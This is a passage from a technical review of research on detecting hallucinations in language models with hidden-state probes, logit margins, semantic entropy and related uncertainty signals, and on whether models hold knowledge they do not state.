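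The last-token results are not fully independent evidence, because information from the name reaches the last token through attention. If blocking that attention changes the output a lot, the last token's hidden state must carry much of that information. Hidden states at the name are better evidence because the model computes them before passing the information on. In LLaMA's middle layers, these hidden states were about 5% shorter for unassociated errors than for right answers, but nearly the same length for associated errors and right answers. The page views, which don't depend on the model, show the same pattern. Still, this mainly confirms that associated errors involve familiar subjects.

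The most informative result is that the probe at the last token reached only 0.69 in LLaMA and 0.63 in Mistral when separating associated errors from right answers. The labels didn't guarantee this. The probe could use anything in the hidden state, including a signal for truth unrelated to the subject's influence. If the model had a strong signal of this kind, the probe should have separated the two groups, whatever the labels were based on.

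That doesn't prove that no such signal exists. Cheang and colleagues read the last token before the answer, and only at the final layer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got their best results for two models of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, near the middle of the network. In Gemma 3 27B, the line break after the answer held information about whether the model would go on to reject it. A probe in the middle layers after the answer might therefore detect more associated errors. It would also help to test a probe on pairs of right and wrong answers that depend equally on the subject, because the labels couldn't influence that comparison.

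### Confident errors despite knowledge

We can't tell from an associated error whether the model also knows the right answer. A model that links Obama to Chicago may or may not also have Honolulu stored. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that Llama and Gemma models gave despite having the correct knowledge. They measured certainty in several ways, including the probability of the answer and semantic entropy. Many of these errors had high certainty and many right answers had low certainty, so no cut-off could cleanly separate right answers from wrong ones.

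*HACK* (2025) calls this certainty misalignment and defines it by three conditions. The model must know the right answer, give a wrong one to a naturally worded prompt, and do so with certainty above a set threshold. The study argues that earlier research linking hallucinations to low certainty may have confused certainty with knowledge, because a model that lacks the right answer can also be certain of a wrong one. According to *HACK*, the misaligned cases form a consistent subset of the errors rather than noise.

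These errors are a problem for any warning system based on uncertainty, since the model isn't uncertain. They are also a problem for a probe that tracks stored knowledge, which should give a high score because the model has the knowledge, even though its answer is wrong. Similarly, probe scores for Gottesman and Geva's fine-tuned LLaMA2 stayed high on subjects whose facts the model still held but no longer gave.

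Rephrasing the question may reveal some of these cases, even if the model gives the same answer every time to the original wording. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear with rephrasing, which it calls semantic illusions, from errors that recur in every wording, which it calls confabulations. If a model answers "Chicago" to one version of a question and "Honolulu" to another, the right answer must be accessible without any change to the weights.

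But this test can overestimate knowledge. It counts a model as having access to a fact if any of the tested wordings produces the right answer, and trying more wordings makes a lucky success more likely. The risk is greatest when there are few plausible answers, as in a question about which of two countries a city is in. Requiring the right answer several times, or in several wordings, would reduce this risk. The test can also miss knowledge, since a model might hold a fact in a form that none of the prompts brings out.

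## Whether models hold correct answers they do not give

Rephrasing a question sometimes brings out a right answer that the model didn't give at first. Some researchers go further and claim that a model's hidden states can identify the right answer even when the model never gives it, which they call hidden knowledge. Their main evidence comes from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in which probes rank possible answers better than the model's output probabilities do. A 2026 study of logic questions suggests that most of this knowledge isn't hidden, because anyone who can see the output logits can recover it. But judging a finished answer is a different task from recalling a fact, so the result applies only partly to factual recall.

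### Probing the words that carry the answer

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) studied free-form answers from the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. A model asked for the capital of Connecticut might name Hartford and then keep writing. Earlier probes usually read the hidden state at the end of the question or reply. Orgad and colleagues instead used a language model to locate the exact answer, here "Hartford", and read the hidden state at the answer's last token. The table gives AUROCs for telling right from wrong answers in the chat models.

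| Signal | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama, trivia | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

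Probing worked best at the exact answer, although the advantage was small for Llama on trivia. A probe trained on one kind of task rarely beat the output logits on another, unless the tasks were similar, such as different sets of factual questions.

Hidden states help to detect errors, but a model can represent that an answer is doubtful without having a better one. Orgad and colleagues therefore sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one with the highest probe score. When they asked the Mistral chat model which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, it answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe selected "Blaenavon", the correct answer.

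The next table gives the accuracy of this method for the Mistral chat model on trivia. Greedy decoding means always taking the most likely next token.

| Questions | Greedy decoding | Most frequent answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Mostly answered correctly | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| One right and one wrong answer about equally common | 32% | 50% | 78% |
| Mostly the same wrong answer, but the right one at least once | 11% | 0% | 53% |

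The contrast is most striking in the last row, partly because of how Orgad and colleagues defined that group. It contains only questions whose most frequent answer is wrong, so a majority vote has to score zero. Choosing at random among the 30 samples scored 15%, but that method also favours frequent answers. If a probe gave every copy of an answer the same score, even random scores would select Blaenavon half the time. But random scores would do badly on questions that the model mostly answers correctly, and the real probe chose the right answer to 89% of those, so it must contain some information about which answer is right.

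Overall, the gains were modest. Accuracy rose from 69% to 73% in the Llama chat model and from 66% to 68% in the base Llama model, where a majority vote also reached 68%. It fell from 63% to 62% in the base Mistral model.

### Defining knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave hidden knowledge a formal definition. Suppose a question $q$ has a set $A$ of right answers and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones, and some score $S$ rates each answer. The model's knowledge according to that score is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

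$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. $K$ is therefore like an AUROC within a single question, except that ties get no credit. A stricter measure, $K^*$, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

Gekhman and colleagues compared three external scores, which use only output probabilities, with one internal score. The external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). For P(True), they showed the model an answer, asked it to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect, and took the probability of "A" relative to "B". The internal score came from a logistic probe on the hidden state after the question and answer. They define a model as having hidden knowledge of a set of facts if the internal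 score gives a significantly higher average $K$ than every external score.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B has to name the company that produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
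| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. By generation probability, "Volvo" scores higher than three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so $K$, the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, is 3/8. P(True) ranks five pairs correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly.

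### Right answers that never appear in 1,000 attempts

The full study covered the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. It used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, because the answers are hard to guess. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another language model judge whether they were correct. For 64% of questions, the reference answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it.

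The probe gave a higher average $K$ than the best external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to $K$ rising from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama and, if the average weights the models equally, about 49% for Mistral. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at judging answers than at generating them.

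For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model had never generated it. This is the best evidence for the strong claim. More sampling would hardly help with these questions, because the model almost never generates the right answer.

When the samples did include the right answer, the probe helped only slightly in finding it. Choosing the highest-scoring of the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the reference answers to the pool would have raised it to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing the answers. Gemma had the largest gap in $K$ but the smallest accuracy gain without the reference answers, from 22.7% to 23.7%. A probe can order most pairs correctly and still rank a wrong answer first, so a large gap in $K$ doesn't mean that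 choosing the top-scoring answer will raise accuracy by as much.

### Could the probe be reading something else?

In the Volvo example, the word "Volvo" appears in the question and in both right answers, but in none of the wrong ones. A rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would also score 8/8, so the example doesn't show that Gemma has the fact stored. The probe's values are also low. Read as probabilities, all six are below 50%, and "Volvo" is only 1.5 points ahead of "BMW Group".

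Gekhman and colleagues' training method for the probe could introduce similar cues. The correct answers used for training came from greedy decoding and had to match the reference answer exactly. The wrong ones came from sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The probe might therefore have partly learned to recognise names in their standard database form. The reference answers they added to the test questions also have this form, which could have led the probe to rank them higher.

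They trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could answer so that it had to compare answers to the same question and could not succeed just by spotting difficult questions. Since $K$ also compares answers within one question, difficulty and fame can't explain the gap. But the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, whereas the external scores used no training. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same labels, with access only to the text or only to the output probabilities.

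### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) investigated how much of such a gap requires access to hidden states in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave Qwen3-0.6B the premises of a logical argument and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. They used 600 valid conclusions and 600 invalid ones, each differing from a valid one by a single change in meaning. For example, a conclusion that the application builds and the module counts as tested became one that the module builds and the application counts as tested.

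The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a linear probe at layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The researchers trained the probe on 29 argument structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 30. Taken alone, these results might suggest that the model's answers hid nearly everything it had computed about validity.

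But the logit margin between YES and NO, which anyone with access to the logits can calculate, had an AUROC of 0.887. The margin tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for every conclusion, valid or not. Its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point at which the answer changes. Suppose two valid conclusions had margins of 3.6 and 3.1 and two invalid ones had margins of 2.7 and 2.2. The model would answer YES to all four, but a threshold of 2.9 would separate the valid conclusions from the invalid ones.

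Villuri and colleagues therefore fitted a threshold $\tau$ on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth:

$$\text{answer YES if } z_{YES} - z_{NO} > \tau$$

Setting $\tau$ to about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well but requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt moved the average margin to almost exactly zero, mostly kept the margins in the same order, and raised accuracy to 82%. Letting the model reason before answering raised accuracy to 90%, so reasoning probably does more than correct the threshold.

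The table gives the results for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Model | Accuracy of written replies | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | Accuracy with fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| 4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| 8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |

The 8B model's written replies were less accurate than the 4B model's mainly because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. Its probe added only 0.008 to the margin's AUROC (before rounding), but the margin put only 2% of right–wrong pairs in the wrong order, so the probe corrected about 40% of those errors. The size of this gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval that starts barely above zero.

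### Bad threshold, misread direction or absent knowledge

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three explanations for answers that carry no information.

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad threshold | ranks well | ranks well | A fitted threshold or worked examples |
| Misread direction | near chance | ranks well | Access to the hidden states |
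| Absent knowledge | near chance | near chance | Nothing that only reads out existing information |

When a direction is misread, the model has computed the answer, but the step that converts the hidden state to logits misses it. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a related problem, in which the signal for the correct option and the signal for the option the model will choose lie in different parts of the residual stream. Adjusting the second signal to match the first during a run improved accuracy. A diagnosis of absent knowledge does not prove that the model lacks the answer, since a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one would find.

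For Qwen3-0.6B on the logic questions, the main problem was the threshold. But the probe's score overstates how much logical reasoning the model had done. With the premises removed, a probe still scored 0.817, apparently because many invalid conclusions were implausible in themselves. When valid and invalid conclusions used the same words in different roles, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises but only 0.592 without them.

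Villuri and colleagues built a maze task to remove such cues. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is correct. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone carries no information about whether it is correct. A probe given only the position scored 0.500.

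On paths of four to six moves, the margin of Qwen3-0.6B had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which suggests that the model had hardly worked out the answer. On paths of two or three moves, where surface cues were absent and the model could partly solve the task, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The margin's lead over guessing was therefore only 43% of the probe's, compared with 83% on the logic questions. More than half of the readable signal on the short paths was missing from the margin, which fits less well with the study's conclusion that most hidden knowledge is already in the logits.

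### Ten features of the visible answer

Villuri and colleagues also had models write a conclusion instead of judging one. They compared hidden-state probes with a classifier that used ten features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness. The text classifier had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856 when the answers were labelled by keywords. When two stronger language models judged the answers, the text classifier beat the probe by 12 to 13 points for the 4B model, for example 0.947 against 0.818 under strict marking.

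The explanation is simply that the models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions. Keyword labels added to the problem because they depend directly on wording that both classifiers can detect. Villuri and colleagues go too far in saying that this reproduces published probing results. If the possible answers to a trivia question are "Caerleon" and "Blaenavon", both are complete, well-formed names, so length and format would hardly help identify the right one. Their result shows that a probe's success on free answers should be compared with a text baseline, but it doesn't show that text features explain why probes succeed on trivia.

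In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) make a similar case against several popular test sets. They report that comparing texts gives an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the sets on which Aiersilan's probes scored almost perfectly. But their formula compares the false answer with the reference answer, so it uses information a real detector would not have. On another set, where this text score was no better than guessing, two supervised probes averaged 0.879 across twelve models. On a third set, which tests whether answers agree with supplied documents, all 22 detection methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

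### From yes-or-no questions to open recall

A badly set threshold could explain why a model always answers YES when it chooses between two answers by whether one number exceeds the threshold. It can't explain why a model never produces a right answer in 1,000 attempts at open recall, where no single threshold determines the answer. Gemma failed to generate "Volvo Buses" because other continuations were much more likely, and adding the same amount to every logit would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

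Adding a constant to every answer's score can't explain the gap in $K$ either, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. P(True) is the margin between "A" and "B" passed through a logistic function, so it ranks answers as that margin does. Gekhman and colleagues had therefore already compared their probe with a logit margin when they compared it with P(True), and the probe still outperformed it by 14% to 57%. Orgad and colleagues' probes also outperformed a similar self-assessment.

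Villuri and colleagues' study suggests that these margins may have been weaker than necessary. When they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the AUROC of Qwen3-4B's margin was as low as 0.03, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. P(True) also uses letters, so the words YES and NO might have worked better, although P(True) worked too well in Gekhman and colleagues' models for the same reversal to have been common.

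Alternatively, the right prompt might bring out the missing answers. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied this in 13 models using only their replies. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it in at least one of two tasks that began with the original Wikipedia text. They counted it as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them asked in reverse. A model might correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

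GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third without reasoning first. Part of this gap arises because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass at least one of two 99% of the time, but all four only 66% of the time. Results for the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and a much smaller share of those they hadn't encoded.

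Calderon and colleagues suggest that models may recall seemingly hidden knowledge only in some contexts. Gekhman and colleagues worded each question just one way, so their 1,000 failed attempts don't rule out that a different prompt would elicit the answer.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would first ask each question in several wordings, in both directions, and with and without reasoning, to find the answers that the model really doesn't give. The right and wrong candidates should be equally well formed and share the same number of words with the question. Comparing candidates within each question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, removes differences in difficulty between questions. They also tested on new facts and checked a sample of the labels by hand, as any such test should.

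Researchers should then compare the probe with two classifiers trained on the same labels. One would use only the text of the question and the answer, and it would have to be fairly simple, because a large language model might draw on its own knowledge of the answer. The other would use everything the tested model's output reveals, including the answer's log-probability and the YES–NO margin under several prompts. For yes-or-no questions, researchers should also fit a threshold before reporting the model's accuracy.

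If the probe still ranked answers better than both, the hidden states would contain information about the right answer that the output lacks. To test whether the model could use that information, researchers would have to steer the hidden states along the probe's direction and check whether the model gave right answers that had never appeared before, and did so more often than when steered equally strongly in random directions.

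## Estimating uncertainty from a single answer

Hidden states can help rank answers, but people will only use them if they work better or need less computation than the alternatives. One alternative is to sample several answers and check whether they agree. Another is to use the probability of the answer's own tokens, which requires neither training nor extra answers. A probe trained on hidden states usually beats both on questions like those in its training data, but it loses much of its advantage on other kinds. In a test on long texts, a simple measure of token uncertainty did about as well as the best probes.

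### What ten answers cost

Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a 50-token answer therefore takes about 800 billion operations, and ten sampled answers take about 8 trillion. Semantic entropy also requires a second, smaller model to compare the answers' meanings. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking whether each answer in a pair implies the other takes two runs, or 90 runs in total. If each new answer is compared with only one member of each existing group of answers that share a meaning, 9 pairs, or 18 runs, are enough when all the answers agree.

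A linear probe on a hidden state with 4,096 entries takes about 8,000 operations, a hundred-millionth of the work of writing one answer. The model has already computed the hidden state, so only the probe has to run. A server can generate the ten answers in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work.

The main obstacles to using the probe are getting access to hidden states, which companies selling access to closed models generally don't provide, and getting training data. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 internal signals in five open models. In Qwen3 8B, probes improved quickly as the training data grew to between 128 and 256 labelled answers, and only modestly after that. Answers are easy to label if the questions come with an answer key, but for long texts a person or another model has to check every claim.

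| Method | Extra answers per question | Access needed | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | none | token probabilities | none |
| Semantic entropy | 2 to 16 in typical tests | sampled answers and their probabilities | none |
| Correctness probe | none | hidden states | answers marked right or wrong |
| Semantic entropy probe | none | hidden states | several sampled answers per training question |

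### Do more samples give a better estimate?

The extra answers don't always improve the estimate. In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested seven base models from the Qwen and Gemma families on 9,960 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 3,610 Google search questions from Natural Questions. They scored each model's greedy answer using up to 16 additional samples. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models.

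| Model and questions | Answer probability | Semantic entropy, 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, trivia | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.826 | 0.844 | 0.871 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Google questions | 0.763 | 0.735 | 0.779 | 0.799 | 0.812 |
| Gemma 3 27B, trivia | 0.883 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.831 | 0.845 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Google questions | 0.755 | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 | 0.710 |

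On trivia, the probability of the single greedy answer beat semantic entropy with 16 samples in all seven models. On the Google questions, semantic entropy was better in the five Qwen models but not in the two Gemma models. Cao and colleagues sampled at a fairly low temperature of 0.5, which makes answers more alike, so semantic entropy might have done better with more varied samples.

Their own method groups the sampled answers by meaning, lists one answer from each group as an option in a multiple-choice question, and adds "None of the above". The model's confidence is the probability it gives to the option containing its original answer. With only two additional samples from Qwen2.5 32B, the method had an AUROC of 0.933 on trivia and 0.840 on the Google questions. Seeing the alternatives seems to help the model judge its answer, so measuring only how much the samples disagree misses some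 of the information in them.

A probe trained on correctness labels can also beat semantic entropy. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, had four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answer trivia questions and then judge their own answers. A sparse probe on the activations had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy and 0.74 to 0.83 for the models' own judgements. Part of the probe's lead comes from its training, since it was the only method that had learned from answers marked right or wrong.

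### What should the probe predict?

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) introduced a way to train a probe without marking any answers as right or wrong. Researchers sample several answers to each training question, calculate their semantic entropy, and train a probe to predict from one hidden state whether the entropy will be high or low. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer to each new question.

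This moves the sampling to the training stage. Cao and colleagues trained such a probe on 6,972 trivia questions, 70% of their set, with 16 additional samples for each. That makes about 112,000 answers, as many as direct sampling would have needed for 6,972 users' questions. The probe therefore saves computation only if people use it on more than 6,972 questions.

Like semantic entropy, the probe misses associated hallucinations that a model repeats in every sample, because it learns to label them as certain.

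Cao and colleagues compared four targets for a logistic regression probe on the hidden state at the second-to-last token of the answer. The first target was whether the answer was correct, and the second was whether its semantic entropy was high. The third was the confidence score from their multiple-choice method, converted to 0 or 1 with a cut-off at 50%. The fourth was the score itself, used as a soft label in place of the usual 0 or 1 in the cross-entropy loss. If the soft label is 0.7, the loss is lowest when the probe predicts 0.7, so the probe isn't trained to treat a doubtful answer as certain.

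In Qwen2.5 32B, the soft-label probe did about as well on new trivia questions as the probe trained on correctness. When Cao and colleagues applied the same probes to the Google questions, the soft-label probe had a substantially better Brier score than both the correctness probe and the semantic entropy probe. The soft-label probe was trained without correctness labels, which is useful when there are many questions but no answer key.

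The comparison is a little unfair to the semantic entropy probe. The Brier score treats a probe's output as the chance that the answer is right, but this probe predicts whether the samples will disagree. It could rank answers well and still get a poor Brier score because its numbers are on the wrong scale. The correctness probe has a related problem, because it learned the average accuracy on trivia and the models are less accurate on the Google questions. So the result is good evidence that soft labels give more usable numbers after a change of dataset, but weaker evidence that they capture a better internal signal.

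### Simple signals work best on familiar questions

Researchers often change the signal, the labels and the probe at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. Srey and colleagues varied these choices separately. They used Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They took about 1,000 questions from each of seven datasets and trained linear probes on 80% of them.

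The simplest signals were hidden states, either at the last token of the answer or averaged over all its tokens and all layers. Another was the lookback ratio, which measures how far an attention head attends to the prompt rather than to what the model has already written:

$$R = \frac{A_{prompt}}{A_{prompt} + A_{answer}}$$

Here $A_{prompt}$ is the average attention per prompt token and $A_{answer}$ is the average per earlier answer token. If a head gives each prompt token 0.03 and each earlier answer token 0.01, the ratio is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. The probe receives one ratio for every head in every layer.

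Srey and colleagues also tested a much smaller signal called internal variance, which consists of three numbers. One is the average entropy of the token probabilities. Another is the circular variance, which measures how far the hidden states of different layers point in different directions:

$$V = 1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \frac{\bar h_\ell}{\lVert \bar h_\ell \rVert} \right\rVert$$

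where $\bar h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, averaged over the answer's tokens. If every layer points the same way, $V$ is 0. If half of them point in one direction and half in a perpendicular one, $V$ is about 0.29. The remaining number is another measure of spread, based on the covariance between layers.

On new questions from the training dataset, hidden states and attention worked best, with average AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.83. Internal variance reached 0.76 and token entropy alone 0.58. A probe given the hidden states of all layers at once did slightly worse than one given their average. Small neural networks improved on linear probes for weak signals but hardly for strong ones, and they generally did worse when the questions changed, so a linear probe is a sensible default.

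The labels mattered more. Some studies mark an answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer. On a set of science questions, the most common version of this method agreed with a human marker on 55% of answers, while a language model agreed with the human on 94%. Probes trained on the language model's labels also had the highest AUROCs. They would have some advantage if the test answers were marked in the same way, but the agreement with the human marker suggests the labels themselves were better.

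Asking the model to give reasoning could make the probes worse even when the answers didn't get worse. In Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, probes on multiple-choice questions were generally weakest when the model gave one sentence of reasoning before its answer. Longer reasoning partly reversed the decline. Srey and colleagues suggest that a single sentence adds stock phrases but little information about whether the answer is right. On a set of harder maths problems, however, reasoning improved both Gemma's answers and the probes.

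### A more elaborate probe that adds little

Dakhmouche and colleagues tried to improve on raw hidden states with a statistical model of how each layer changes them. For each layer, they fitted one Bayesian linear regression to cases where the language model had answered correctly and another to cases where it had answered wrongly. Each regression predicts the change in a hidden-state entry from the previous layer. They then calculated which of the two made the observed change more likely:

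$$r = \log \frac{p(\text{change} \mid \text{previous layer, right})}{p(\text{change} \mid \text{previous layer, wrong})}$$

Suppose an entry changes by 1.0. The "right" regression predicted 0.8 and the "wrong" one predicted 0.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then $r$ is 1.2, so the change is about 3.3 times as likely under the "right" regression. A sparse logistic regression combines these ratios across the network into one score.

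They trained the layer models on 99,842 multiple-choice questions and tested the method on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam-style questions. The table gives AUROCs. They combined each probe's score with the highest answer probability, which by itself is the baseline.

| Model | Highest answer probability | With raw hidden states | With Bayesian layer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.812 |
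| Qwen3 8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.770 |

Dakhmouche and colleagues emphasise the improvement over the answer probability, but this improvement is large only for Qwen3 8B. Using the raw hidden states gave nearly all of it. Fitting a bell curve to each entry, with no regression on the previous layer, worked about as well as the Bayesian version. The results therefore support using hidden states, but not adding the Bayesian regression.

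### What survives a change of questions

Three of Srey and colleagues' seven datasets contain questions with short free answers, two contain yes-or-no questions and two contain multiple-choice questions. This let them test a probe on another dataset in the same format and on datasets in different formats. The average AUROCs in the table cover all five models for familiar datasets but only Qwen3 8B for the others, so small differences between columns don't mean much.

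| Signal | Familiar dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hidden state | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Last hidden state | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Average token entropy | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

Probes on hidden states or attention worked almost as well on new topics, but they lost most of their value on new formats. Lookback ratios were the best signal on new datasets in the same format and almost useless in a new format. This makes sense because a multiple-choice question lists its options in the prompt and a trivia question doesn't, so the model divides its attention differently. A probe can learn attention patterns that precede right answers in one format but don't apply to another.

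Internal variance kept its AUROC of about 0.75. A probe that uses only three numbers has little opportunity to learn the peculiarities of a format. But using few numbers doesn't guarantee transfer, as the results for token entropy show. A probe on a single number learns little more than whether high values are a good or bad sign. If that relationship reverses on the new questions, the probe ranks answers backwards, and its AUROC can fall to 0.39. Srey and colleagues saw such reversals for both measures of spread when each was used alone, so the stability of internal variance may depend on combining them.

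Which signal works best may also depend on the model. In Gemma 3 12B, hidden states and attention again lost most of their advantage in new formats, but the ranking of the other signals changed substantially. Internal variance worked in Qwen3 8B, but anyone using it in another model would still need to test it there.

### Checking the claims in a long text

A single score isn't much use for a biography with twenty true claims and five false ones. A linear probe can instead score each token as the model writes it, using one weighted sum per token. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses token-level scores to detect made-up entities, such as people's names, during generation.

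Srey and colleagues scored whole claims in texts of up to 512 tokens, which three models wrote about 500 people, places, works and events. A language model split the texts into claims, and another judged whether each was true. In one text, Qwen3 8B credited the invention of Wi-Fi to "Victor W. Grantham" of Hewlett-Packard, who apparently doesn't exist. Probes trained without any long texts scored this claim at 0.09 or less.

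These probes were trained on about 7,000 short answers from the seven datasets, so both the format and the topics were new. The table compares average AUROCs over eight types of text. Semantic entropy used five samples and the other methods used one.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Probe on internal variance | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
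| Best probe or combination of probes | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Average token entropy, no training | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, no training | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The differences between the leading methods are about as large as their statistical error. Srey and colleagues conclude that probes trained on benchmarks are a practical starting point when no labels are available for the new task. That is true compared with sampling, which takes more computation, but in this test there was no clear reason to prefer the probes to average token entropy. Token entropy also needs only one text, and it did equally well without any training. The best probe differed from model to model, and nobody could have known in advance which to choose.

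Labels from the new task help, but mostly on very similar texts. In Qwen3 8B, a probe on the last hidden state, trained on 256 claims from biographies, had an AUROC of 0.78 on other biographies from the same collection. The AUROC fell to 0.65 on biographies from a second collection, written from almost the same prompt. Some of this drop may come from a change in the labels. The judge had reference texts only for the first collection, and it marked 33% of the claims as true there and 67% in the second.

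Srey and colleagues also had one model read another's text and applied probes to the reader's hidden states. On texts written by Qwen3 8B, a combination of probes gave an AUROC of 0.69 in the smaller Qwen3 4B, compared with 0.67 in Qwen3 8B itself. For Gemma's texts, too, the results were slightly better with Qwen3 4B than with Gemma itself. This method can be used with closed models, whose hidden states are inaccessible, because an open model can read their output.

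If a probe works as well on the hidden states of a model that only reads an answer as on those of the model that wrote it, the probe is probably responding to how plausible the text is rather than to anything only the writer could know. Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models also supported this interpretation. A probe may be useful for finding false claims even if it provides little evidence about the model's self-knowledge.

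### Teaching the model to state its uncertainty

Most users see only text, so it would help if the model could express the internal signal in words. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train Gemma 3 4B to do this. Before training, 97.7% of its confidence ratings on 1,000 trivia questions were at or near the maximum, and their AUROC was only 0.554. On the same questions, the entropy of the model's first token had an AUROC of 0.701 and a probe on the last layer at the end of the answer had 0.805, so the model had much more information about its errors than its stated confidence conveyed.

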